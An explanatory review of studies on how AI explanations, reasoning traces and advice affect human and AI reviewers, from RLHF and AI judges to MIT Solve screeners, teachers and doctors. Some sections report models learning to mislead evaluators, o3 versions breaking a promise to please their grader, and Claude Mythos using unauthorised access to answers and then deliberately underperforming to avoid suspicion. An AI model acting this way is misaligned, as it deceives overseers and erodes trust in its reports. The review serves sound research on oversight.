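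For a reviewer, the difference between the trace and the final answer may matter more. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of traces and no final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt called for a single answer, and a short reply has little room to discuss hints. Whatever the cause, someone who read only the final answers would usually have missed the hint's influence.

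### When reasoning traces are informative

Traces still carry a good deal of information. In Young's stricter count, more than two-thirds of the influenced traces disclosed the hint that had led the model to a wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations helped predict the behaviour of all 18 models they tested.

Sometimes a model's reasoning trace helps it reach the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word in its trace and correctly answered 1. Models process text in chunks of several letters, so writing out the letters probably helped it count them. A reader can check each step of such a trace, which is much harder with an *after-the-fact explanation*, one written to justify an answer already fixed.

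The hint experiments may also make traces look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns against counting keywords, because a trace may mention a hint only while checking an answer the model reached another way. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who similarly argue that traces can help people monitor a model even when they do not mirror its computation exactly.

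A trace is therefore more useful to a reviewer for finding problems than for ruling them out. If the trace mentions the manager's note, the officer can follow that up, but the note may have decided the recommendation even if the trace does not mention it. A later section covers whether reading a trace makes people better reviewers.

### Training on human approval

Developers often refine a model through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score well on the reward model. If raters approve of some wrong answers because the arguments sound good, this process could teach the model to write such arguments.

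*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks, using small models that are now far out of date. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. The students could run the program on their own test cases.

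The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either a general reward model based on chatbot users' preferences or one based on ratings of arguments for this kind of question. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in evaluators' approval | False acceptance rate, before → after training |
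|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward model it fell slightly, by 1.8 points according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain why the rates rose. The evaluators didn't become lazier either, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

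Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. It also supported wrong answers with real quotations from the passage that left out the rest of the evidence, which was hard to catch even for evaluators who compared the quotations with the text. The model's programs became harder to read, and faulty ones more often passed the evaluators' own tests.

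In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on how these results came about. They examined the code and found that neither reward model for the question task received the passage, so both could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The model in training received so little of each passage that about 86% to 88% of examples lacked enough information to determine the answer. It could therefore learn to write persuasive arguments but could hardly learn to answer correctly.

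Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, supplying the full text and using a newer model that could handle it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. To separate the effects of the two changes, they then kept the newer model but cut the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text had mattered a great deal. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the original pattern also depended on the older model or other details of the set-up.

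Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people short of time cannot check a long document either. They add that popular training software commonly cuts text short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still do it.

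The critique repeated only one of the three experiments and did not use human evaluators, so it did not measure whether people would also have accepted fewer wrong answers. For the programming task, it reported less severe cuts, affecting roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the researchers did not rerun the training. The original false acceptance rates therefore remain a valid record of how people judged those particular models. They are poor evidence that RLHF in general makes models misleading, but better evidence of what can happen when the judge that supplies the reward cannot see the source. This reading fits Wen and colleagues' finding that a model rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often.

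### AI judges and plausible explanations

Many developers now use AI models as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. An AI judge can read the whole source but may not use the evidence in it, so access to the source does not necessarily solve the problem with Wen and colleagues' reward models.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI judges pictures, each with a question and a proposed answer, but no answer key. The pictures included medical images and charts, and 96 of the 180 proposed answers were wrong. The researchers kept the answers the same and changed only the explanations. Some explanations were written after the answer, some were reasoning traces produced along with it, and some used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery or appeals to experts.

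| Average of 14 AI judges | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| After-the-fact explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges accepted more correct and more incorrect answers, and on average became no better or worse at telling them apart. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, which alone would not have revealed the drop of about 13 points in the catch rate. The hypothetical team of credit officers showed the same pattern. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification.

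Two controls tested whether any added text would have had this effect. The *vacuous* explanation was a paragraph of generic phrases about careful examination and key visual elements. It made the judges slightly less willing to accept answers. The *mismatched* explanation was a reasoning trace from a different question of the same type. For example, a question about which country had the second-lowest income came with an account of disease in Tajikistan. Mismatched explanations made all 14 judges less willing to accept answers and raised the false alarm rate on correct answers by about 31 points. An explanation therefore had to support the particular answer to make judges more willing to accept it.

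When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, adding a plausible one led to acceptance 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for the vacuous text. The difficulty of the questions did not fully explain the effect. On a separate set of easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly themselves, yet persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they caught from 84% to 77%.

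Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna caught more wrong answers with explanations than without, although Luna did worse with them on another set of pictures. Catch rates fell most for smaller open models. The commercial judges ran with the least reasoning their settings allowed, so they might do better with more. Telling the judges to be conservative raised the average catch rate by about a quarter compared with explanations alone, but it made one judge slightly worse.

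Such a judge could teach a model to write plausible explanations regardless of whether its answers are right. Suppose a developer gives a model one point whenever an average judge from this study accepts its answer. The figures for after-the-fact explanations imply these expected scores:

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain from explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.127 |
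| Right answer | 0.767 | 0.874 | 0.107 |

Without an explanation, a correct answer scores 0.191 points higher than a wrong one. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer raises its score by 0.127 points, about two-thirds as much, and is often much easier than finding the right answer. The vacuous control suggests that the model would have to tailor the explanation to the answer to get this gain.

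This calculation is an inference from the judges' behavior. Cai and colleagues note that developers use such judges in training, but did not train a model this way themselves. They also studied answers that were wrong rather than incomplete. AI judges can miss omissions too (see the later section on clinical notes).

### Models that follow the grader

A flawed grader does more damage if the model learns to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. Ordinary tests cannot easily detect this, because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two aims by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved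 at different points in one training run.

The researchers made two copies of each model version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped those preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

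| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed what it had learned about the grader, even when this meant going against the company's leadership. The choice was often explicit in its reasoning trace. The researchers found a similar trend in programming style choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the average tendency to prefer the grader's style over that of users or leadership grew during training. Preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between other authorities.

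These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend varied between tasks. The documents probably also affected behaviour, since both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often after reading them.

Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of the same tendency in newer models. They cite an Anthropic report in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Such reasoning does not always appear in a model's traces. Monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

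None of this work measured how complete the models' explanations were. If graders reward explanations that sound complete, a model that follows its grader's preferences will presumably write them even when the file contains little evidence. Researchers could test this directly with the same method. They could teach one copy of a model that the grader rewards admitting gaps in the evidence and another that it rewards confident explanations, then give both a credit file that is missing the customer's current contract.

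## Innovation screeners at MIT Solve, with and without AI reasons

MIT Solve, an organisation within the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for start-ups that work on social problems. Its staff normally reject about half of the applications before outside judges see any. As applications multiplied, the staff ran short of time, and in 2024 MIT Solve let researchers test whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could help. Some screeners saw only the model's recommendations and others also saw its reasons, so the researchers could separate the effect of the reasons from that of the advice. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report the results for 228 screeners, who made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals.

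### Five criteria and two and a half minutes

The researchers drew the proposals at random from 531 entries to a challenge on making good health care available to more people. Screeners reject a proposal if it fails any of five criteria. They regard three as objective: whether the product is at least a prototype, whether it addresses the challenge, and whether it relies on technology. The other two are matters of opinion: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

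An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes how the AI system worked. GPT-4 judged each criterion in a separate prompt that included examples of MIT Solve's past decisions. It wrote around 200 words of reasons and then gave a percentage chance that the proposal met the criterion. The researchers counted anything under 75% as a fail, so a proposal given a 70% chance of meeting a criterion failed it. They chose this threshold because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries, and they call it somewhat arbitrary. At this threshold, GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48 proposals.

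Of the 228 screeners, 72 were experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and other affiliates), and the other 156 were students and recent graduates. Each person worked in two of three conditions, in random order: no AI recommendation, a recommendation on each criterion, or a recommendation on each criterion with reasons. In all three, screeners could open the full application and an AI-written summary of it, so they had some help from AI even in the condition without recommendations.

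Screeners had a two-and-a-half-minute timer for each proposal. Reading five sets of reasons at 200 words each takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, so screeners could not have read them all in the time, let alone compared them with the application. They took about as long in every condition, so any time spent on the reasons probably left less for the proposal itself.

### Agreement with the AI

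AI advice made screeners 19 percentage points more likely to reach the same decision as GPT-4. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the newest version, puts agreement at 54% for screeners who did not see the recommendations and roughly 75% for those who did, whether or not they also saw reasons. The reasons hardly mattered on average, but the 2024 working paper shows a difference when the figures are broken down by what the AI recommended.

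| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreement without AI advice | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

GPT-4's written reasons made screeners about 12 percentage points more likely to follow a rejection on a subjective criterion, but had no detectable effect on whether they followed the other two kinds of recommendation. A likely explanation is that even a recommendation without reasons tells the screener which criterion the proposal failed. If GPT-4 rejects a proposal for having no prototype, the screener can look for one in the application. But if it rejects a proposal as not good enough, the screener has nothing specific to check, and the written reasons supply an argument the screener would otherwise have to construct.

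The advice also made screeners stricter overall. They passed 68% of proposals without it, 62% with bare recommendations and 57% with reasons.

Lane and colleagues report that AI advice had its largest effect when GPT-4 recommended rejection. This is true in percentage points, but screeners also disagreed with rejections more often to begin with. Without advice, 22% disagreed with GPT-4's passes and 62% with its rejections. Recommendations without reasons removed nearly half of the disagreement about passes (10 of 22 points) and about a third of the disagreement about rejections (22 of 62 points), so GPT-4's rejections were not more convincing in themselves. But adding reasons increased agreement only with rejections. The higher initial disagreement can't fully explain this, because one in eight screeners still overruled a recommendation to pass, which left room for agreement with passes to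 rise too.

Experts followed the AI's rejections as readily as students did, and the reasons influenced both groups to a similar extent. The groups differed only when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal and gave reasons, which mainly influenced the students. This is hard to reconcile with Romeo and Conti's conclusion that professional experience is the best protection against automation bias. However, the researchers defined experts by their connection to MIT Solve, and someone can review for MIT Solve without knowing much about health care. Also, the radiologists in Dratsch's study were looking for something that was either there or not, whereas experience cannot settle whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's time.

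### Persuasive wording, consistency and mouse clicks

In the 2025 paper, Lane and colleagues found that screeners were more likely to agree with the AI when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. They suggest that screeners used coherence as a shortcut, much as jurors do in Pennington and Hastie's story model. One model wrote all five sets of reasons from one application, but a screener who sees that they are consistent may feel that five separate checks have reached the same result. If GPT-4 misclassified a start-up as having an idea but no product, it could repeat the mistake under the prototype, technology and quality criteria, and the reasons would be consistent because they shared an error.

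The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that reasons increased agreement. The researchers randomly assigned which screeners saw reasons, but GPT-4 wrote only one set of reasons for each proposal. A plainly weak proposal would tend to get both consistent reasons and many rejections, whatever the wording. To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers would need to show different screeners more and less persuasive reasons for the same recommendation, as Cai and colleagues did with AI judges.

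The researchers also counted mouse clicks in three of the four groups, leaving out MIT Solve's staff. They treated more clicks as a sign that a screener was examining the proposal more closely. They used the natural logarithm of the number of clicks, so an increase of one unit means about 2.7 times as many clicks.

When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on an objective criterion and gave reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. Each extra unit of clicking raised the odds of a pass by 33%, relative to the trend among screeners without AI advice. Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners doubted the stated reasons and looked for evidence to justify passing the proposal. The estimate for recommendations without reasons was in the same direction but not statistically significant, so the data don't establish that the reasons made the difference.

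The pattern for subjective criteria was different. Among screeners who saw bare recommendations, each additional unit of clicking was associated with 19% lower odds of passing the proposal. Lane and colleagues interpret this to mean that these screeners looked for whatever had made GPT-4 reject the proposal and often found something, while screeners who were given the reasons had less need to search. This fits the time limit, and it would mean that screeners used the reasons as a substitute for reading the proposal instead of a guide to it. But screeners chose how much to click, so disagreement with a recommendation may have caused the clicks, as screeners looked for support for their own view. Clicks also don't show what screeners read or how carefully.

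Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a stronger conclusion from the newest version, that the reasons worked "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The researchers found that screeners made fewer *productive overrides*, their term for correctly rejecting a wrong recommendation, when they were given reasons. In the terms used for the credit officers, reasons lowered the catch rate.

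In interviews after the 2024 experiment, several screeners asked to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Lane and colleagues thought this would help most with the subjective criteria, but noted that it would require more time and effort from screeners, which the AI was supposed to save.

### Judging quality when nobody knows the right answer

A higher rejection rate is not bad in itself. MIT Solve needs to reject about half of its applications, and staff said in interviews that people tend to give a proposal the benefit of the doubt when they see no clear reason to reject it. Whether the AI improved the decisions depends on which proposals deserved to go forward, and there is no established set of correct answers to check against. Even a start-up's later success would be an imperfect measure, since it depends partly on whether anyone funded it.

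The researchers therefore used experts who had examined the proposals more thoroughly than a screener could in two and a half minutes. For the 2024 working paper, outside judges rated the proposals on several aspects of quality. The abstract of a mid-2025 version, reposted by Ethical Psychology (2025), refers to "in-depth expert evaluations". In the newest version, according to Okoone, the benchmark was the decisions of four experts. Rejecting a proposal that the experts would have advanced was a *false negative*, and passing one that they would have rejected was a *false positive*.

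The interpretation of the experiment changed between versions of the paper. The 2024 version focused on how far screeners followed the AI. It described the reasons as a possible basis for dialogue between screener and machine, and suggested that they might prompt people to evaluate proposals more critically. But its title posed the "narrative advantage" as a question, and in a supplementary analysis, screeners given recommendations alone chose better proposals than either screeners without AI or screeners who also had reasons. By 2025 the title referred to a "paradox". In that version, both groups with AI advice did better than the group without it, but adding reasons made screeners more compliant without improving quality. In the newest version, as Wright reports it, recommendations alone improved decisions and recommendations with reasons did not.

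All three versions report that recommendations without reasons helped and that adding reasons did not help further. The versions differ on whether recommendations with reasons were better than no advice. The numbers of screeners and proposals were the same in each version, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured quality or analysed the data. It is therefore unsafe to conclude from this experiment that a reviewer is better off with no AI than with an AI that gives reasons.

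In the newest version, Okoone also reports that reasons reduced false positives but substantially increased false negatives. The 2024 agreement rates give a rough idea of what this could mean for a good proposal. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly rejects one on a subjective criterion, and screeners agree with it as often as they did on average with rejections on subjective criteria. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each proposal independently and discuss it only if they disagree, so the proposal is lost without discussion when both reject it.

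| | One screener rejects it | Both screeners reject it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 24% | 0.24 × 0.24 = 6% |
| Recommendation alone | 44% | 0.44 × 0.44 = 19% |
| Recommendation with reasons | 56% | 0.56 × 0.56 = 31% |

A second reviewer is a much weaker safeguard when both reviewers have read the same argument. The calculation is only illustrative, because screeners may have been better at resisting wrong rejections than right ones. An outside judge can still reject a weak proposal that gets through this stage, though it wastes some of the judge's time, but no one reads a good proposal again after screeners reject it.

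Lane and colleagues worry most about promising but unusual proposals, and they describe their evidence on these as suggestive. The experiment had only 48 proposals, of which GPT-4 rejected 28, so the number of wrong rejections must have been small and a few odd cases could have had a large influence. It also had fewer participants than the roughly 400 planned in the trial's entry in the Innovation Growth Lab database. The benchmark is also an opinion, so if experts share a taste for conventional projects, an AI that learned from past decisions could match their judgement closely and still reject the proposals that would have done the most good.

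MIT Solve later adopted an AI screening tool. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* says the tool estimates how likely a proposal is to advance and sorts applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". In 2025 MIT Solve received more than 2,900 applications, which would have taken over 190 hours to screen by hand. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that the tool halved screening time while maintaining quality. It also reports that AI advice brought decisions closer to those of experts, with the largest effect for novices, and warns that persuasive reasons may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas. Novices could gain more than experts even if both followed the AI equally often, because novices' initial decisions were further from the benchmark.

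### Short explanations for shift planners

Explanations do not always make people more likely to follow AI advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a system that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, which the planner can accept or decline. For example, it might suggest giving a nurse the day off because forecasts show the early shift will have too many staff. The researchers used questionnaires, eye tracking and spoken comments to study how nurses and shift planners responded to several variants. Participants found the explanations useful, but the explanations did not significantly affect whether they accepted the advice or how confident they felt.

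These explanations differed from GPT-4's in ways that may account for the result. They were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and came from the calculation itself. The system scores each plan by adding up penalties for staffing problems and broken rules, and the explanation is the penalty that the change would reduce most. This is faithful but incomplete, because it leaves out the change's effect on every other penalty. The system also highlights the suggested change in the shift plan, where a planner can see who else is working that day, whereas a screener at MIT Solve had to find the relevant passage in a long application.

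Rollwagen and colleagues also tested showing people how uncertain the AI is, a common proposal for reducing over-trust. Their system showed each forecast with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Participants often misinterpreted the range, and it made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence helps only if it leads people to check the forecasts that are actually doubtful, which is hard when they have misread the range.

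### Teachers and a harsh AI grade

The MIT Solve experiment can't show whether people defer to a harsh judgement because an AI made it, since nobody received the same recommendations from a person. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment that made this comparison, published by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in *PNAS Nexus*. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece each reviewed a piece of student work in their own subject, with a checklist showing which parts of the answer were right and wrong and a suggested grade of five out of ten. The researchers attributed the grade to an AI system for some teachers and to a human colleague for others.

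The suggested grade was always wrong by three points. It was too harsh in one version, where the student deserved an eight, and too generous in the other, where the student deserved a two. Using equal errors in both directions avoids a problem in the MIT Solve study, where screeners had more room to move towards a rejection than towards a pass. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the correct one.

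When a grade was too harsh, the error that remained after teachers corrected it was 22% larger if they believed the grade came from an AI rather than a colleague. When the grade was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

The teachers deferred to the AI even though they rated it as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most did not want to use it. Their stated attitudes, like those of the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study, were a poor guide to their decisions. In the harsh version, however, teachers who thought the AI able and responsible deferred to it more, and these perceptions accounted for over half of the effect. The researchers suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of rigour. This is plausible, but it cannot be proved from the ratings, because the experiment varied the label and the direction of the error,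 not what teachers thought of the AI's ability.

The AI gave no reasons in this experiment, so people can defer to a machine's negative judgement without a written argument. The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, and slightly stronger in the humanities than in science and mathematics. That last difference resembles the MIT Solve result for subjective criteria. But a checklist made the correct grade easy to work out, and each teacher made only one decision, about a deliberately wrong grade. Teachers who use such a tool every week would also see many correct grades, and could become either more trusting or better at recognising its mistakes.

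## Doctors given ChatGPT advice with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors still follow wrong advice from ChatGPT when they can choose when to consult it and have been trained to check its answers. The Greek teachers, by contrast, saw the AI's grade whether they wanted it or not. *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026.

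### Six cases, three with errors

The 44 doctors came from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary medical references or both. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

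A hypothetical case, not one from the trial, shows what this might require. A man has sudden, severe chest pain. The AI diagnoses a heart attack and cites his age, his high blood pressure and the pain, all of which appear in the case description. The description also gives a much lower blood pressure in his left arm than in his right, but the advice leaves this out. That difference points to a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. The doctor has to notice the difference, know what it suggests, and realise that clot-dissolving drugs for a heart attack could kill this patient.

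Three reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors listed three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and suggested up to three next steps. The best choice of diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative earned 9, and every other correct item earned 1, so choosing the wrong diagnosis greatly lowered a doctor's score. The original plan, in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the best choice only 2 points.

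| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for top diagnosis alone | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The groups' average reasoning scores differed by 11.6 points, or 14.0 after the researchers' adjustments. Both figures cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with planted errors was twice as large, or 23 to 28 points. It was smaller than that if doctors who noticed an error also began to doubt the sound advice.

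NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Because the planted errors could not mislead doctors who never opened the recommendations, the same reasoning gives a gap of 33 to 40 points on the flawed cases among doctors who opened them.

### Misled by bad advice, or just without good advice

These figures probably overstate over-trust, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than no advice. A doctor who spotted a planted error and ignored it would still have had to solve that case without AI help, while doctors in the other group had a correct answer to consult.

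An earlier trial by the same team suggests how much that help raises scores. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors with AI training worked on up to six cases, with or without GPT-4o. Those with it scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. This is about as large as the estimated gap on the flawed cases in the later trial, so the loss of good advice could explain the whole gap. Doctors in the later trial also scored roughly 62% on the flawed cases, by the same estimate, well above the unaided doctors' score in the earlier trial. The comparison is rough, because the two trials had different participants and may have differed in difficulty. Still, the later trial doesn't establish that flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

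A third group without AI, like the students without alerts in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, would have settled this. Another solution is to record each doctor's answer before showing the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and could change their own. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 instances (35%) where the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer after seeing CORA's.

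*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in *npj Digital Medicine* that directly measured how often clinicians notice errors, which a diagnostic score does not show. Junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o, and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

### What the trial says about AI training

Ashoo also reports that AI training made no difference to automation bias in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, but the trial could not have shown this because every participant had received the training. Doctors with 20 hours of training were still susceptible to errors in the advice, though untrained doctors might have done worse.

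Training may help doctors get more out of an AI system when its advice is good. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a trial in the United States. The trained doctors in Pakistan improved by 27.5 points with a similar model. Training may explain the difference, but the doctors in Pakistan may also have had more room to improve. If training makes doctors more willing to use the AI, it could also expose them to more of its mistakes.

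Deferring to ChatGPT was also a reasonable habit for these doctors. In the earlier trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than doctors who used it, so many of them would have done better by following it more closely. But doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university that ran the trials. Qazi said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. The doctors' training had covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong, but they still needed some way to tell which cases these were.

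### A traffic light from three other models

A follow-up trial tried to give doctors this information. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to two groups. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also received a two-part *nudge*, a change in how the advice appeared that left doctors free to decide for themselves.

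The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, explains how the nudge worked. When a doctor opened the advice, the top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that was a traffic light for the case, whose colour depended on the average confidence that three other models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) had given the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. The researchers had generated all the advice beforehand, so doctors could not ask follow-up questions.

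Suppose that ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 85%. Some invented ratings then give these signals:

| Confidence of the three models | Average | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90%, 40% | 75% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 60% | 86.7% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 99% | 99.7% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

The doctor sees orange both when one model's rating indicates serious doubt, as in the second row, and when all three ratings indicate near certainty, as in the third. Showing the lowest rating, or all three separately, would distinguish these cases.

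Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is unlikely to be zero but could be very small. The 7.6-point gain is an average across flawed and sound advice, so it does not show whether the warnings led doctors to reject good recommendations. The table below gives three hypothetical combinations of effects that would produce the same average, and what each would mean in a clinic where only one recommendation in ten was flawed.

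| Effect on flawed cases | Effect on sound cases | Average, half flawed | Average, one in ten flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 points | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20.2 points | −5 points | +7.6 | −2.5 |
| +10.2 points | +5 points | +7.6 | +5.5 |

In the second row, the nudge helps in the trial but does harm in the clinic, where it causes more needless doubts about sound advice than useful doubts about flawed advice. The third row is also possible, because a green light could encourage a hesitant doctor to accept a correct diagnosis. A hospital considering such a system would need separate results for sound advice and flawed advice.

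The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show which of them helped. The accuracy figure by itself seems unlikely to have done much, because it was the same for every case and so couldn't help doctors tell which recommendations were wrong. It may even have been too reassuring, since half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong and any figure above 50% overstated their reliability.

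If the traffic light was responsible, doctors may have become more critical, or they may have deferred to the light instead of to ChatGPT. The results would look the same either way unless all three models approved a wrong recommendation. This may happen more often with natural errors than with planted ones, because one of the three raters, GPT-5.1, belongs to the same model family as the ChatGPT-5.1 that produced the advice. GPT-5.1 may well repeat ChatGPT-5.1's own mistakes when rating them, but it might never have made the claims that researchers planted. Adding models from other companies reduces this problem but does not remove it, because medical models can also agree on a wrong answer, the subject of *Unanimously Wrong* (2026). Researchers could test for deference to the light by marking a few wrong recommendations green.

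### How far the results carry over to practice

Planting errors let Qazi and colleagues give both groups in the first trial the same cases and ensured there were enough errors to study. But a planted error may be easier or harder to notice than a natural one. It may be easier if the person who changed a diagnosis left in reasons that no longer fit it, and harder if they hid the change well. The natural errors that LUMS describes seem to have been mostly omissions, which leave fewer clues in the text.

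Errors were also far more common in the two trials in Pakistan than they would be with a good system. Half of the flawed group's recommendations were wrong, while CORA got about one in eight questions wrong in the subset that three doctors each rated. As in the film-trivia experiments, doctors might trust an AI more if it is usually right, so in practice they could be less likely to catch any single error.

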